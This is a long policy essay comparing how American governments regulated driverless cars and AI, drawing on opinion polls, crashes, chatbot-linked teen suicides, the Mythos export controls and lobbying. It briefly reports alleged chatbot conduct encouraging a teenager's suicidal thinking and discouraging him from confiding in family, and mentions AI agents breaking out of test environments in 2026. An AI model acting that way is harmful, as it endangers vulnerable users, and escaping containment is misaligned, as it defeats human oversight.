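People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable riding in one than people who haven't. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 40% of those who had ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of everyone else (*5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a similar difference in a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. In that survey, 72% of those who had ridden before were at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of those who had not.

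Batur and Pendyala conclude that experience with self-driving cars strongly shapes attitudes. It probably has some effect, but people who were already comfortable with the cars are also more likely to ride in one. Riders also differed in education. About 18% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in one, compared with 3% of people with some college or an associate degree. A survey that questioned the same people before and after their first ride would be much better evidence.

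People who had ridden in self-driving cars were just as likely as others to want control over them. Three in four Americans wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and as many thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation. A city with many satisfied passengers may therefore still want strict rules, as San Francisco did.

Living near robotaxis doesn't seem to reassure people by itself. In June 2026, 36% of respondents in Austin considered the vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston, according to Fox 4's *Poll* (2026). At least 80% in each city wanted companies to report every collision to the government. An advocacy group, Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States, sponsored the poll. Nationally, opposition to robotaxis in one's own town has fallen slightly, from 56% in an earlier YouGov poll to 51% in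 May 2026.

Concern about AI, however, did not fall as more people used chatbots. The share of adults who used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, though Pew changed the question slightly. Among adults under 30, concern about AI rose from 42% to 55%. Younger people are more relaxed about driverless cars than older people. In YouGov's survey, 30% of adults under 30 wanted much more regulation of the cars, compared with 73% of those 65 and older.

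One possible reason is that people who fear the car will drive badly can see how it drives during a ride, even if a single trip is little evidence about crash rates. People who use a chatbot can see whether it is helpful, and far more of Pew's respondents thought chatbots helped their productivity than hurt it. But people can't find out by using a chatbot whether they will lose their jobs to AI.

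### Party differences

In 2021, Pew found that 69% of Democrats feared too little regulation of self-driving cars, while 59% of Republicans feared too much. In 2023, only 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats feared too much regulation of chatbots, according to Governing. Most of the difference between the two surveys therefore came from Republicans. Joe Biden was president during both surveys, so a change of president can't explain the difference.

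By 2026, similar shares of Democrats (67%) and Republicans (69%) told YouGov they were very or somewhat worried about self-driving cars. Three months earlier, the House subcommittee that approved the new SELF DRIVE Act had split along party lines. These results are compatible because a Republican can dislike driverless cars and still distrust government rules for them.

Republicans were at first more concerned about AI than Democrats, but by 2025 the two parties were about equally concerned. Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that concern rose among Democrats from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, and fell among Republicans from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. Tech Brew (2025) lists three other polls that found similar agreement between the parties.

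The parties have also switched places on whether they trust the government to regulate AI. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in it. By February 2026, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt that way, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Donald Trump returned to the White House between those dates, so people were probably judging the president as much as the idea of regulation.

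Democrats were still more likely than Republicans to want more regulation. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in August 2024, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more that the government would do too little than that it would do too much. ScienceBlog reports that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, in what seems to be the Annenberg poll. The second question was about the government's record so far, which may partly explain the wider gap.

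### Did lawmakers follow opinion?

Most people worried about self-driving cars from the start. Worry about AI was less common at first. Before 2023, fewer than four in ten Americans were more concerned than excited about it. People also answered Pew's question about regulation differently for the two technologies, so the public, like lawmakers, distinguished between them.

Regulation of driverless cars matched public opinion only in part. In 2021, 71% of respondents told Pew that the cars would be more acceptable if regular accident reports were required, and NHTSA had begun requiring crash reports that year. But in 2017 the House voted to allow more of the cars on the road while most people were wary of them, and hardly any state required the human driver that 87% wanted.

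Public opinion fits the American response to AI better, at least at first. Concern jumped in 2023, the same year as Biden's agreement with AI companies and his executive order. But concern was as high when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and when he signed his own safety accord in 2026, as it was when Biden signed the order. Since concern hardly changed over that time, it can't explain why federal policy reversed twice.

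Comparing countries leads to a similar conclusion. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a 25-country Pew survey in which about half of adults in the United States, Italy and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI. The median across the 25 countries was 34%, so Americans were among the most worried people surveyed. Italy and Greece were under the EU's AI Act, while the United States had no comparable federal law.

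Opinion may still have mattered through salience, meaning how much attention people give an issue. People answer poll questions even about subjects they never think about, and politicians can safely ignore a worry that few voters act on. In 2017, only 35% of Americans had heard a lot about driverless vehicles. By February 2026, 49% used chatbots and 5% had ridden in a driverless car, so a politician who talked about the dangers of AI was discussing something that about half the audience used.

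## Did visible harm shape the rules?

A single accident can make people care about a subject they had ignored. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls such accidents focusing events. His book *After Disaster* examines earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some of them changed public policy. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. It also does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. Groups that already wanted new rules can then cite the event as a reason for them, while groups that prefer the existing rules try to play it down.

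In 1978 the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, including Baruch Fischhoff, asked 76 people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies on features such as whether people chose the risk and whether it could kill many at once. Two qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the pattern in the ratings. Nuclear power scored high on both, although people thought it killed very few in an ordinary year. Slovic later found that people wanted stricter regulation of the dangers they dreaded more. Almost forty years after the 1978 study, Americans still ranked risks in much the same way.

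Together these ideas suggest that governments make stricter rules when people can picture the victims. Car crash victims have names and families, so we would expect governments to have regulated self-driving cars more strictly than language models, and to have tightened the rules after each bad crash. But Slovic's work also allows for the possibility that people might dread a frontier model before it had hurt anyone. Cars are familiar and usually kill a few people at a time, while a frontier model is new, few people understand it, and the disasters that experts warn about could kill thousands.

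California regulated self-driving cars more strictly than language models. But its legislature passed the law behind its permit system for the cars in 2012, six years before a self-driving car first killed a pedestrian, so that death can't explain the permits. Looking at what governments did after each event is a better way to test whether visible harm shaped the rules.

| Event | Harm | Rules already pending | What followed |
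|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe, March 2018 | Pedestrian killed | Two bills in Congress | Arizona suspended Uber; both bills died |
| Cruise robotaxi, San Francisco, October 2023 | Pedestrian badly injured | No major new state rules | Cruise lost its driverless permits; new state law in 2024 |
| Waymo robotaxi, San Francisco, October 2025 | Cat killed | Revision of California's rules | Proposed city resolution |
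| Waymo robotaxi, Santa Monica, January 2026 | Child slightly hurt | The same revision; SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | Two federal investigations |
| Waymo fleet, San Francisco, December 2025 and July 2026 | Blocked streets | The same revision, adopted in April | State penalties for blocking emergency crews |
| Suicides of teenagers who used chatbots, 2023 to 2025 | Deaths | Almost none on companion chatbots | Laws in New York and California |
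| Anthropic's Mythos model, April 2026 | No known injury | State frontier laws; federal preemption plans | Federal reviews and export controls |

### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot write rules, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the human operator, who was looking down toward her phone.

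The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) reports a similar pattern in experiments with imaginary crashes. When a person and a machine shared control and both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than when it alone was at fault. Having a human operator in the car may therefore have reduced the pressure to regulate the software.

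Uber changed more than the government did. It stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its tests. According to the NTSB's full report, the company resumed in December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. It had also rewritten the software to brake in an emergency even when braking could only soften the impact.

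The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for a testing permit, with experts reviewing each application. It also wanted NHTSA to make companies submit safety reports, but the reports stayed voluntary. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* reported that only 23 of the 66 companies with California testing permits had submitted one. Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, said that some of the reports were detailed and others were "marketing brochures." California had approved rules in February that allowed testing without a driver, and it let them take effect two weeks after Herzberg's death.

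The death mattered more in Congress, where it helped stop a bill, the AV START Act. Safety groups asked senators the next day to delay the bill until the NTSB had finished its investigation, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Safety Groups Urge Senators to Delay Consideration* (2018). A Senate aide said opponents were using the crash "as ammunition," according to the NZ Herald. A month later, *Self-Driving Bill Faces Unclear Path In Senate* (Laing, 2018) described critics as emboldened by the death and by a Tesla crash in California.

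But the bill had stalled before the year of the crash began, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Bills Stuck in Park Until 2018*. Days before Herzberg died, five Democratic senators wrote that self-driving cars should be "no more likely to crash than cars currently do," according to the Office of Senator Tom Udall. The law firm Baker Donelson attributes the bill's failure to senators' concerns about cybersecurity, privacy and arbitration, and does not mention the crash. The opponents already had their arguments ready, which fits Birkland's account of how groups use a disaster. The prediction that a victim brings strict rules doesn't fit, since the next binding federal measure on the technology, NHTSA's crash reporting order, came more than three years after the crash.

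### Cruise and the missing footage

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The human driver fled, but most of the attention went to the robotaxi.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety by not telling officials about the dragging at first. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with the federal government, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. In 2026, the California Assembly Transportation Committee still listed Cruise as the only company to have lost both of its driverless permits.

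No other company lost a permit over the crash. In March 2024, five months afterward, the state's utilities commission let Waymo expand to Los Angeles. The regulators punished a company they no longer trusted but kept the rules under which they had given it permits. If Cruise had given a full account on the first day, it might have kept its permits, or at least received a shorter suspension.

Broader rules came slowly. In 2024 California passed AB 1777, which lets police issue notices for driverless cars, but it did not take effect until July 2026. The DMV did not adopt its revised rules until April 2026. The Cruise crash was probably one reason for both, but San Francisco's fire department had already been complaining for months that robotaxis got in its way. The results were mixed, since the notices carry no set fine and the DMV's new rules also allow driverless trucks.

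### A cat, a child and a traffic jam

In October 2025 a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Neighbors built a shrine, and the story spread worldwide. Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed a nonbinding resolution asking the state, which controlled the permits, to let voters in each county decide whether to allow robotaxis. Although KitKat was easy to identify and mourn, the rules did not change. Within a month of the cat's death, Waymo began offering freeway rides and the DMV approved its larger service area.

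On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had slowed from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The estimate for a human driver came from Waymo's own model, so outsiders had reason to want an independent check.

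Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations. Eighteen days after the collision, however, the House subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act, and in March NHTSA proposed dropping some equipment requirements. Federal policy continued in the same direction, even though an injured child near a school should have been close to a perfect focusing event.

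California's government responded more firmly to traffic jams. Waymo cars stalled during a San Francisco power failure in December 2025 and got stuck again on July 4, 2026, among more than 100,000 people who had come for the fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) describes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for new standards. He wrote that the controls emergency workers use to move a car by hand had reportedly failed, and he wanted proof that the fleet could handle a large incident. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith called the jam an "early warning sign" because a future one might trap people or delay firefighters.

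*SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that a city supervisor wanted to fine companies that got in the way of emergency crews. By early October, the state had a similar rule, which penalizes a company if its car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Despite the jam, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's wider service six weeks after the fireworks.

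On November 17, the DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on California's freeways. The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* gives the same reason. According to SFist (2026), Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways in four metropolitan areas in May to improve how they handled construction zones, a day after it suspended all service in four other cities because of extreme weather and flooding.

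A regulator can learn more from a repeated fault than from a single injury. Perhaps no driver could have avoided the Santa Monica collision, but a car that keeps entering construction zones will probably do so again. The DMV could also act on a hazard before anyone was hurt, because Waymo needed a permit from the agency.

### Why a safer fleet can do more visible harm

Waymo said it was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County alone, according to CBS News. At that scale, even a very safe fleet will have serious crashes.

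About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. At that rate, human drivers covering 200 million miles would cause an average of 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 deaths. A fleet five times safer would cause an average of 2.4 ÷ 5 = 0.48 deaths over the same distance. If deaths happen independently, the chance that such a fleet causes at least one is 1 − e^−0.48, or 38%.

| Miles driven | Deaths expected with human drivers | Safety of the fleet | Deaths expected with the fleet | Chance of at least one |
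|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 2.4 | 5 times safer | 0.48 | 38% |
| 2 billion | 24 | 5 times safer | 4.8 | 99% |
| 2 billion | 24 | 10 times safer | 2.4 | 91% |

Between the first row and the last, the fleet becomes twice as safe per mile but drives ten times as far, so it kills five times as many people. A newspaper could truthfully report that robotaxi deaths had risen even though the cars had never been safer. The fleet in the last row also spares about 22 people who would have died with human drivers, but nobody can identify them, so they don't hire lawyers and their relatives don't testify at hearings.

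The calculation is only a rough guide to actual robotaxis, which drive mostly in cities, often at low speeds, while the national rate includes fast rural roads where crashes are deadlier. Human drivers would also have a 9% chance of covering 200 million miles without a death, so a robotaxi record of no deaths over that distance would be encouraging but would not prove that robotaxis are safer.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

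A government that wanted only to reduce deaths might accept a car slightly safer than a human driver, but people surveyed want much safer cars than that. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019) gave 499 people in China descriptions of traffic at different risk levels. One group judged human-driven cars and another judged self-driving cars, and the researchers compared the risk levels that equal shares of each group would accept. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than that of existing traffic.

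With the American death rate as the baseline, the fleet five times safer would just pass the first test. It would have to drive more than 8 billion miles per death to pass the second.

*How Safe Is Safe Enough? Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Extreme Safety Demands for Self-Driving Cars*, by Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021), reports three experiments with 4,566 participants on why people demand so much safety from self-driving cars. One reason was a general distrust of decisions made by algorithms. Another was that most people think they drive better than average, a belief the researchers found hard to change. People who believe this have little use for a car that is only safer than the average driver.

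Answers about hypothetical cars may overstate how much safety people demand in practice. Waymo's passengers took a million rides a month without waiting for proof that the cars were a hundred times safer. But Slovic's early work found that people tolerate a risk better if they choose it. Passengers agree to the risk and pedestrians don't, which may be why the same city can have both satisfied riders and angry neighbors.

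### Teenage suicides and companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Another family sued Character.AI over the 2023 death of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado.

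Laws followed quickly. In May 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a state budget that included a law on companion chatbots, meaning those that keep up a personal relationship with the user. Companies must have a way to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to a crisis service, and they must regularly remind users that they are talking to a machine.

California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia filed her lawsuit. Garcia campaigned for the bill, and Newsom signed it on October 13. It requires companies to have a suicide protocol, to take steps to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexual images, and every three hours to remind users they know are minors that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. SB 53, which Newsom had signed two weeks earlier, gives injured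 people no such right.

This case fits the theory better than any other in either history. The victims were known by name, and their parents had transcripts, so legislators could read what the chatbot had written. Children's attachment to a machine their parents don't understand also comes close to what Slovic meant by dread and unfamiliarity. In September 2025, Garcia and Raine's father testified before a Senate subcommittee, and senators from both parties were sympathetic. When Trump signed his order against state AI laws that December, he excluded child safety laws from those he wanted Congress to override.

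Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064 the same day because he feared it would amount to a ban. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or certain other dangers. SB 243 regulates how companies run chatbots but doesn't require them to get permission before releasing one.

Legislators also acted without knowing how often chatbots contribute to suicides. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and said ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. Character.AI and Google, which had close business ties, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided those cases.

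In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. As with a large fleet of cars, some deaths would occur among so many vulnerable users even if the chatbot never made anyone worse. Regulators can compare self-driving cars' deaths per mile with those of human drivers, but nobody has a comparable figure for conversations, so it is hard to say whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. This uncertainty is a reason to collect better data, but it doesn't excuse a chatbot that encourages a child to die.

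### Frontier rules without victims

Most laws on frontier models came before anyone could point to a comparable victim. The EU's governments agreed to cover general-purpose systems six days after ChatGPT was released, and Biden's 2023 order, SB 1047 and SB 53 all dealt with disasters that no model had yet caused. Sponsors of such bills could not cite actual incidents until the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments.

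Visible harm seems to help explain what the companion chatbot laws cover and when they passed, but it doesn't help explain the frontier laws. Legislators addressed the injuries that people had already suffered through laws separate from the frontier laws. Supporters of frontier rules had to rely on forecasts, and in California they lost the parts of SB 1047 that would have let the state forbid a release.

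The federal government moved faster after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the general public at first. In June, Trump issued an order on voluntary government reviews, a notable change from his earlier decision to revoke Biden's reporting rule.

In mid-June the administration went beyond invitations and imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, citing national security. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. Two weeks later, the administration let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). *US releases powerful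 Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a new model a limited release the same day. By mid-July, officials were deciding which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

The federal government wrote no binding rule for three years after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, but it took two products off the market within about ten weeks of Mythos, which had no known victim. This is partly because a president can use export controls on his own authority, while the AV START Act had to pass the Senate. But Trump also had to want to use them, and a demonstration of what a model could do to banks and hospitals evidently alarmed his administration more than a death had alarmed the government of 2018.

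Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, treats the episode as further evidence that the United States needs a more stable system of regulation. To order a car recall, NHTSA has to identify a defect, and the manufacturer can contest the finding. Officials had no equivalent procedure for a dangerous model, so they used an export law.

Slovic's account fits Mythos better than Birkland's does. Mythos was unfamiliar, and the damage people imagined was widespread and hard to control. Slovic's respondents wanted strict regulation of dangers like this, whether or not they had killed many people yet. Mythos could still count as a focusing event, because Birkland's definition includes events that reveal the possibility of greater harm. But almost any impressive new model reveals some possibility of harm, so applying the definition this broadly makes the theory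 hard to disprove.

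## Did company lobbying shape the rules?

Google was the only company campaigning for Nevada's self-driving car law in 2011, and nobody at the hearing opposed it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson had described this kind of politics in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), where he classified policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or on many. A small group with a lot at stake will hire lobbyists, while people who each stand to lose a few dollars rarely organize.

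Wilson used the term client politics for a policy that benefits a few people at a small cost to many. The few usually win because hardly anyone resists. If a policy benefits many people and only a few pay for it, as with limits on factory pollution, the few have a strong reason to fight it. Such a policy passes only if someone rallies the public, which Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. If the winners and the losers are both organized groups, their fight often ends in compromise or stalemate. If almost everyone pays and almost everyone benefits, as with Social Security, lobbyists matter less.

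In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. When voters ignored the subject, politicians deferred to corporate managers, who understood it better, and the managers usually got what they wanted. Managers lost much of this advantage once voters began to care.

| Proposal | Who stood to gain most | Who stood to lose most | What Wilson's theory predicts | What happened |
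|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada's car law, 2011 | Google | Other road users, each slightly | Easy win for Google | Passed within months |
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2026 | Carmakers and robotaxi companies | Drivers, injury lawyers, state regulators | Fight between organized groups | Stalled after a 12-11 vote |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | The public | A few AI developers | Failure, unless someone rallies the public | Passed, then vetoed |
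| Federal moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | AI companies | The public, musicians, state officials | Win for the companies, unless the losers organize | Senate removed it, 99-1 |

Culpepper's theory leads to similar predictions. Google should have done well in 2011, when few voters had heard of its cars, and AI companies should have had more trouble after 2023. But Wilson's categories leave some room for interpretation. A car that really is safer benefits everyone on the road, so a supporter of the Nevada law could have denied that it was client politics.

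### Google in Nevada and California

*How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (Associated Press, 2014) traces Google's campaign to a conversation at a Las Vegas trade show in January 2011. David Goldwater, the lobbyist who later presented the bill, advised a leader of Google's car project to start in Nevada, which favored light regulation, before trying California. Google felt some urgency because a bad accident might otherwise prompt legislators to act.

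Nevada's governor and other officials took test rides and were enthusiastic afterward. The bill passed so quickly that carmakers had no time to influence it. Google then helped with the detailed rules. The state's motor vehicle department had only months to regulate a technology its staff didn't know. Its director, Bruce Breslow, had been fascinated by driverless cars since the 1964 World's Fair and moved money from other projects to cover the $200,000 cost. He credited a Google lawyer with suggestions that made the rules much shorter and less burdensome. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith attended one drafting session where Google, rather than the department, responded to the carmakers' suggestions.

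In California, Google again offered rides and promised safer roads and new jobs. State senator Alex Padilla, an engineer by training, agreed to sponsor a bill and rode to the bill's launch in a Google car. He said Nevada's law helped him persuade colleagues, who did not want a leading local company to take jobs elsewhere.

Carmakers did not want to be liable if Google attached its equipment to one of their cars and the equipment failed. Trial lawyers, who represent injured people and usually want more defendants to sue, lobbied to keep the carmakers liable, and won. Howard Posner, a legislative analyst, objected that the bill would allow cars with nobody inside before the technology was ready. Padilla refused to change this, and Posner took that to mean that Google refused. Padilla said his office made the decisions.

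The jobs argument was weaker than it sounded. The Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada is riding shotgun in self-driving car industry* later quoted Goldwater as saying the Nevada law had a "tremendous economic impact," and the state had licensed four more companies by then. But Smith told the paper it wasn't clear that passing a law had led to more testing anywhere.

Google may not have needed the laws either. The Associated Press wrote that driverless cars had almost certainly been illegal, but Smith and Calo disagreed. If they were right, Google's lobbying gave it legal certainty. In California, the 2012 law Google had asked for also led to one of the strictest permit systems in the country, which later constrained the company.

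### Uber in Arizona

Uber's dealings with Arizona are unusually well documented because reporters obtained hundreds of emails between the company and Governor Doug Ducey's office. According to The Guardian's *Arizona governor and Uber kept self-driving program secret, emails reveal* (2018), Uber praised Ducey lavishly and promised his state money and jobs. In June 2015 it opened a support center in Phoenix that would employ 300 people. That August, Ducey issued his order welcoming self-driving cars on the same day he and Uber announced a $25,000 gift to the University of Arizona. Uber later said it had suggested some of the order's concepts.

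The company also asked for a seat on the committee that would oversee the testing, but did not get one. All eight members worked for the state, and only one was an expert on the technology. By March 2018 the committee had met once and had issued no recommendations.

Uber told Arizona Governor Ducey's office in August 2016 that its cars would start driving themselves that weekend, and asked for the name of someone "discreet" in the Phoenix police. The Guardian called this a secret program. Ducey's spokesman called that "100 percent false," according to CBS News' *Emails reveal Uber's cozy relationship with Arizona governor*. 12 News, a Phoenix television station, also doubted that the program was secret, since Ducey had publicly invited self-driving cars a year earlier and Waymo was already testing there. But the station confirmed that Arizona did not require companies to report on their test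 drives or their cars' safety, so the public had little way to know how well Uber's cars drove.

In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 cars that Uber was testing without a permit. Uber trucked its cars to Arizona, where Ducey welcomed them. The threat to leave for a more lenient state, which Padilla's colleagues had worried about in 2012, was real in this case.

The emails show that Uber had easy access to Governor Ducey, but not that Uber changed his mind. He had campaigned as a friend of business and may have wanted light rules anyway. The Guardian notes that Michigan and Florida were at least as permissive as Arizona, so a state could adopt similar rules without Uber courting its governor in the same way.

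### Unions and trial lawyers

Opponents organized once driverless vehicles threatened particular jobs and lawsuits. Unions won an early concession in 2017, when the House limited its bill to vehicles under 10,000 pounds (Insurance Journal, 2017). This excluded the heavy trucks that many members of the Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, drive for a living.

Trial lawyers had more influence over the Senate's version. On a Monday in the bill's last weeks in 2018, their association said it could support new language on arbitration and state lawsuits. By Friday it had read the rest of the draft and opposed it. The bill's cosponsor John Thune called the lawyers "a big part of the equation" for winning Democratic votes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*. Government Technology reported that Greg Walden, a Republican congressman,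 later complained that the lawyers had made a deal in the House, then asked for more changes, and still withheld support when senators agreed to them.

The 2026 SELF DRIVE Act faced a larger coalition. In *Disregard for consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice*, Schmidtke, Brooks, Doroshow and colleagues (2026) wrote to the House subcommittee on behalf of consumer and safety groups. They compared the bill's safety case to a quiz that manufacturers write and grade themselves. They objected to defining the software as the driver, since a state can't ticket software or suspend its license. They also objected that companies could still force injured passengers into private arbitration.

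The trial lawyers' association wanted a ban on forced arbitration too, along with a named company responsible for each car's driving, according to its chief executive (Lipsen, 2026, *Transportation issues take center stage in Washington*). Unions mostly raised safety concerns. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), told senators that firefighters and road crews depend on vehicles behaving predictably. Even an insurers' association opposed the bill "as currently written" because it would override state laws (Insurance Journal, 2026).

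Tesla, Honda and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the bill. The two carmakers praised it in statements to Fox News, and the Chamber warned in its *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* that China was ahead in miles driven and vehicles in operation. Carmakers had been Google's rivals in 2012, but by 2026 several of them wanted the same national rules that Waymo did.

Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls the lawyers the biggest obstacle to safer cars and points out that they profit from crashes. But their published demands concern who pays after a crash, and a company could meet all of them and still run driverless cars. The Teamsters' demands are harder to meet. According to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026), their spokesman said the union would fight any bill that didn't require a human operator and provide for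 local control. A robotaxi with a human operator on board saves the company little money.

The unions did better in the states than they had in the previous decade. By May 2026, labor groups had helped block bills in at least eight states, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* lists Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington among the states where the Teamsters helped defeat a bill.

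In Washington, D.C., council member Charles Allen tried to win over the opponents. After a ten-hour hearing in July 2026, he revised his robotaxi bill to give rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively and to spend part of the fees on retraining them. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes the labor provision as one no other city had tried. The bill also barred forced arbitration, made the operator the legal driver, and capped fleets at 200 vehicles per company and 800 citywide.

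Allen chaired the committee that considered the bill, but the committee voted it down on November 12 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). The revised bill offered the trial lawyers most of what they had asked Congress for, but it still allowed cars without a human operator, which the Teamsters opposed everywhere. The companies also had less to gain from the revised bill, since they would have needed another law to go beyond 200 vehicles and, by Rogers's estimate, could not have charged fares before 2028.

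### The EU's AI Act

OpenAI was lobbying the European Union months before it released ChatGPT. TIME magazine obtained a paper that the company sent to EU officials in September 2022, when governments were deciding whether general-purpose systems should count as high-risk. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not itself high-risk, though people could use it in high-risk ways. The company later said that officials had asked for its views.

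OpenAI wanted the law not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and the version Parliament approved in June 2023 did not. But Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, and many officials already thought the law should focus on how AI was used. Parliament also added separate duties for foundation models, so OpenAI did not escape regulation.

The companies had plenty of access. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence, counted 97 meetings about AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Companies and their trade associations attended 84 of them, civil society groups 12 and academics one. The count does not cover what anyone said, and even a strict regulator would have reason to ask companies that build AI for technical advice.

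European companies lobbied as well. In June 2023, more than 150 executives, including some from Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter warning that Parliament's version of the AI Act would hurt Europe's competitiveness. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral AI, a new French developer. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha both stood to gain when their governments resisted binding duties for models in November 2023.

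The final law exempted many open-source models from some of its paperwork, which helped Mistral, but it kept binding duties for developers. In February 2024, soon after the deal on the law, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. The partnership embarrassed politicians who had presented Mistral as Europe's independent alternative to the American companies.

In July 2025 dozens of European chief executives asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years, both for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models. The Commission later proposed a delay for high-risk uses but left the main duties for models in place. Culpepper's theory would predict this result, because the rules for models had attracted more public attention than any other part of the law.

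### SB 1047

SB 1047 divided AI companies. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should handle the risks instead. Google and Meta opposed it too, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which argued that it would hurt startups. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and eight other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported the bill.

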